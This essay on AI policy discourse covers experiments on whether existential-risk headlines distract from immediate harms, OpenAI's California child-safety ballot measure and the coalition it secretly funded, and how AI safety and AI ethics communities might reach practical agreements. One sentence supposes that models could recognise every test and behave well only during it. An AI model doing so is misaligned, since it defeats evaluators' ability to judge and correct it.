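Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this worry in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions on one topic, which was AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New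 York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the ratings, compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

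| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harm. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. Participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whichever headlines they had read.

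Only one result favours the critics, the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harm. It narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051) after the adjustment for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi had registered. Without that adjustment, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects at the usual 5% threshold. The larger third experiment did not repeat the fall. Weighted by the number of participants, the two results average to a fall of about 0.1 on a ten-point scale. This calculation is rough, because participants rated different numbers of statements, but it suggests that any distraction was small.

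*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on a forum popular with safety researchers, welcomes the finding but objects to Hoes publicising it with the phrase "sci-fi doom". The phrase offers some reassurance that the finding was not biased in the safety community's favour, since it suggests that Hoes did not want to help that community.

The experiments did not test the most important form of distraction, which is competition for an institution's money and time. A person can worry about two risks at once, but a foundation cannot spend the same $5 million on both preventing extinction and auditing benefit programs, and a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings on AI has to divide them between topics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears of extinction must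 not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The article also raises the possibility that talk of extinction attracts more investment into the digital economy, at the expense of people in poorer countries. The experiments cannot test either claim because they only showed headlines once to people in Britain and the United States.

The evidence about institutions is limited and mixed. The 2026 International AI Safety Report omits bias and privacy, which suggests distraction, but that year's Singapore agenda features child safety and mental health prominently, which suggests otherwise. A better test would be to count grants, hearings and new laws on each kind of harm before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, and compare the changes with those in countries where the statement got little attention.

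### Shared language as a tactic

Companies can also adopt other people's concerns because it helps them. One case began in California in 2025, when lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed a bill on children and chatbots that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media dropped their competing ballot measures and proposed a joint one, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*. The joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, would require companies to identify young users and protect them.

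A group called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked child safety organisations for their endorsement. Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* reports that organisers did not know OpenAI had founded and funded the coalition. At least two organisations withdrew when they found out. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* adds that neither the coalition's messages nor its website mentioned OpenAI, which had reportedly pledged $10 million to promote the measure.

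Other groups objected to the measure itself. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter warning that the measure protected children only from "severe harms", which did not include emotional distress caused by companion chatbots. If voters approved the measure, changing it would require a two-thirds vote of the legislature. In March the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and its allies asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. They said it would limit families' ability to sue, when at least seven families were suing OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

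OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions, but a January 2026 state filing by the company gives the coalition's official name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". OpenAI's role was therefore not completely secret, though a small charity that gets a friendly email is unlikely to search the state's lobbying records. Common Sense Media said the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, had presented the partnership as a way to get most of what he wanted for children.

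OpenAI later supported SB 1119, a bill in the legislature. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, its head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), praised the bill's independent audits and limits on targeted advertising, and said the bill built on OpenAI's earlier work, including the ballot measure. This support makes it harder to argue that OpenAI wanted only to prevent regulation, though it may still have wanted to influence which regulation it got.

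Campaigners choose their language strategically too. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise people who want stricter AI governance to talk less about extinction and more about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. They tested their messages on 1,063 people.

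A critic could call this bait and switch, because someone might join a campaign to protect her job and then discover that its leaders mainly want a treaty on superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues can answer that effective governance needs public support, and that it isn't dishonest to start with harms people already care about. They also published their advice openly. The campaign would deserve the criticism if its leaders stopped working on jobs once they had enough supporters.

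Bristow and colleagues note that companies can profit from stories about powerful, uncontrollable AI whether or not the stories are true. An ulterior motive therefore does not make a company's claim false. The same applies to claims about child safety, so it is more useful to examine what a company's proposal would do than to guess whether the company is sincere.

### Who gets invited

Organisers can produce agreement just by choosing the participants. Suppose 300 of a field's 1,000 researchers consider a hazard urgent. If 60% of them accept an invitation to a conference about it, but only 10% of the other 700 do, 180 of the 250 participants (72%) will consider it urgent, compared with 30% of the field.

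The choice of question can also make experts appear to agree. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise a 2023 survey, run by an organisation that focuses on existential risk, which asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. A respondent who considers the probability impossible to estimate has no good way to say so, and a reader who sees only the median answer may think that experts agree on it.

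The best reply is to look for the same agreement among people who weren't selected for their opinions on risk. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of randomly chosen researchers who had published AI papers with a survey of the British public. The researchers were much more optimistic, with 87% thinking that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Yet when given a list of harms, both groups most often chose the same three, which included disinformation and cybercrime. Few of the invited researchers responded, and using one list for both groups makes overlap more likely. Still, some shared concerns clearly exist outside conferences on AI risk.

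When judging an agreement, it is harder to account for people who never had a chance to object. According to LAist, John Bennett, who directs one of the groups behind the critical letter, was first alarmed that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone with OpenAI, without the advocates who had worked with it on earlier legislation. The two parties could agree on the measure partly because the most likely opponents were absent.

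### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein disputes an assumption behind much of this criticism, that real agreement requires shared reasons. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observes that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they cannot agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, three judges might all rule that a city cannot evict a tenant without notice. One may care about the tenant's dignity, another about efficient housing markets and the third about precedent, but their judgment only has to explain that the city gave no notice.

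The idea is older than its name, as Sunstein shows by opening the Tanner Lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* with John Stuart Mill's remark that people with different ultimate standards often agree on "secondary ends". In a later article, Sunstein (2007) describes the opposite kind of agreement, in which people accept an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" but differ over what it requires. Such phrases help a country adopt a constitution, but judges then have to decide what they mean. Agreement that "AI should be safe" is abstract in this way, whereas agreement on a rule that developers must report serious incidents within three days is agreement on a specific requirement.

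In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI policy. They recommend setting a theoretical dispute aside when it is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. In one of their historical examples, a public quarrel between two leading figures in nanotechnology in the early 2000s turned the field into a caricature and wasted a chance to promote its responsible development. In a more successful case, opponents of missile defence in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and built links with officials and Soviet scientists, which prepared the way for the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles.

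For AI, Stix and Maas suggest cooperation on military uses, disinformation, the publication of research that people could misuse, and technology that secretly shapes what citizens think. In the last area, a privacy researcher might fear companies that manipulate their users today, while a longtermist might fear a government that uses AI to preserve its values forever. Both could support a law that forbids governments to secretly change the political views a chatbot expresses, without accepting each other's reasons.

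### When such agreements break

This kind of agreement is strongest when it concerns a specific measure that each side would want even if the other lost interest. Stix and Maas warn against stopping at a vague principle such as "responsible AI development". The two sides would then have given up the chance to resolve their differences and gained no policy in return.

Budgets are harder to agree on than measures. Suppose ethics and safety researchers share $10 million and both want an incident database that costs $4 million. They can approve the database without discussing their reasons. But to decide whether the other $6 million should pay for audits of hiring software or tests of whether AI models can help people make biological weapons, they have to return to the dispute about whose harms should take priority.

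The same dispute reappears when people decide how strict a measure should be. Someone who thinks a new model might kill millions of people may want outsiders to test it for a year before release. Someone who mainly fears biased answers may think a month is enough, and may worry that only the largest companies could afford to wait longer.

An agreement can also end when circumstances change. The missile treaty that Stix and Maas cite lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build the defences the treaty prohibited. Support for outside testing of AI could weaken similarly. If models learned to recognise every test and behave well during it, a safety researcher might give up on testing and demand a halt to development. An ethics researcher could still find the tests useful for measuring bias in models that have no reason to hide it.

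Stix and Maas acknowledge most of these limits. They call such agreements a stopgap and admit that a hasty agreement on one policy could end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy.

The proposal is a good answer to the complaint that people use words differently or have incompatible worldviews, because it assumes that they do. It is a much weaker answer to complaints about who sets the terms and who gets invited, because a measure can satisfy every participant for different reasons and still ignore the people who were left out. It also does not exclude companies that join for their own advantage, since it does not require good motives.

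### Four tests, applied to children and chatbots

Four tests can help distinguish real agreement from agreement in name only: whether the communities spend money together, whether each accepts a measure that requires its own side to give something up, whether their members write texts together, and whether they still agree once somebody names a remedy. The danger that chatbots pose to children is a good test case because nearly everyone considers it serious. It is one of the seven policy areas in the 2026 Singapore agenda and one of the six dangers the red lines campaign names.

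Shared research has some funding, but not much. In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million to an international scientific network (*Supporting research on AI and children's safety*). The network will develop tools that researchers from any community could use to measure AI's effects on children. But the money comes from one company rather than a joint budget, and it is a fifth of what OpenAI had reportedly pledged to promote its ballot measure.

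The record on accepting sacrifices is mixed. OpenAI supported independent audits and limits on targeted advertising, both of which could cost it money. Age checks are a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than for a new competitor with fewer engineers. Letting families sue freely would probably cost OpenAI more than any other concession, and its critics say the ballot measure instead restricted their ability to sue. Privacy advocates would also have to make a sacrifice, because a company that checks ages needs to know more about all its users, including adults.

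A company and one of its critics wrote the ballot measure together, so it appears to pass the test of joint authorship. But a broader alliance, including child safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organisations, formed to oppose it and backed the letter that EPIC signed. It therefore matters who the co-authors are and whom they left out, as well as how many fields they come from.

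Naming a remedy divided people at first. The coalition lost supporters and other groups attacked the ballot measure, but some agreement survived. On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed a set of laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). A majority of legislators had therefore agreed on specific rules, which is much stronger evidence of agreement than a shared slogan.

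A month later, OpenAI and its former partner, Common Sense Media, disagreed about whether ChatGPT for Teens was safe. OpenAI had launched the product with what it described as built-in safeguards. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested it extensively, found failures in five key areas and called it an "unacceptable risk". The partnership had evidently not stopped the group from criticising OpenAI. But the two organisations had written rules together and still could not agree on whether a chatbot was safe for teenagers, and an independent audit would help only if both trusted the auditor.
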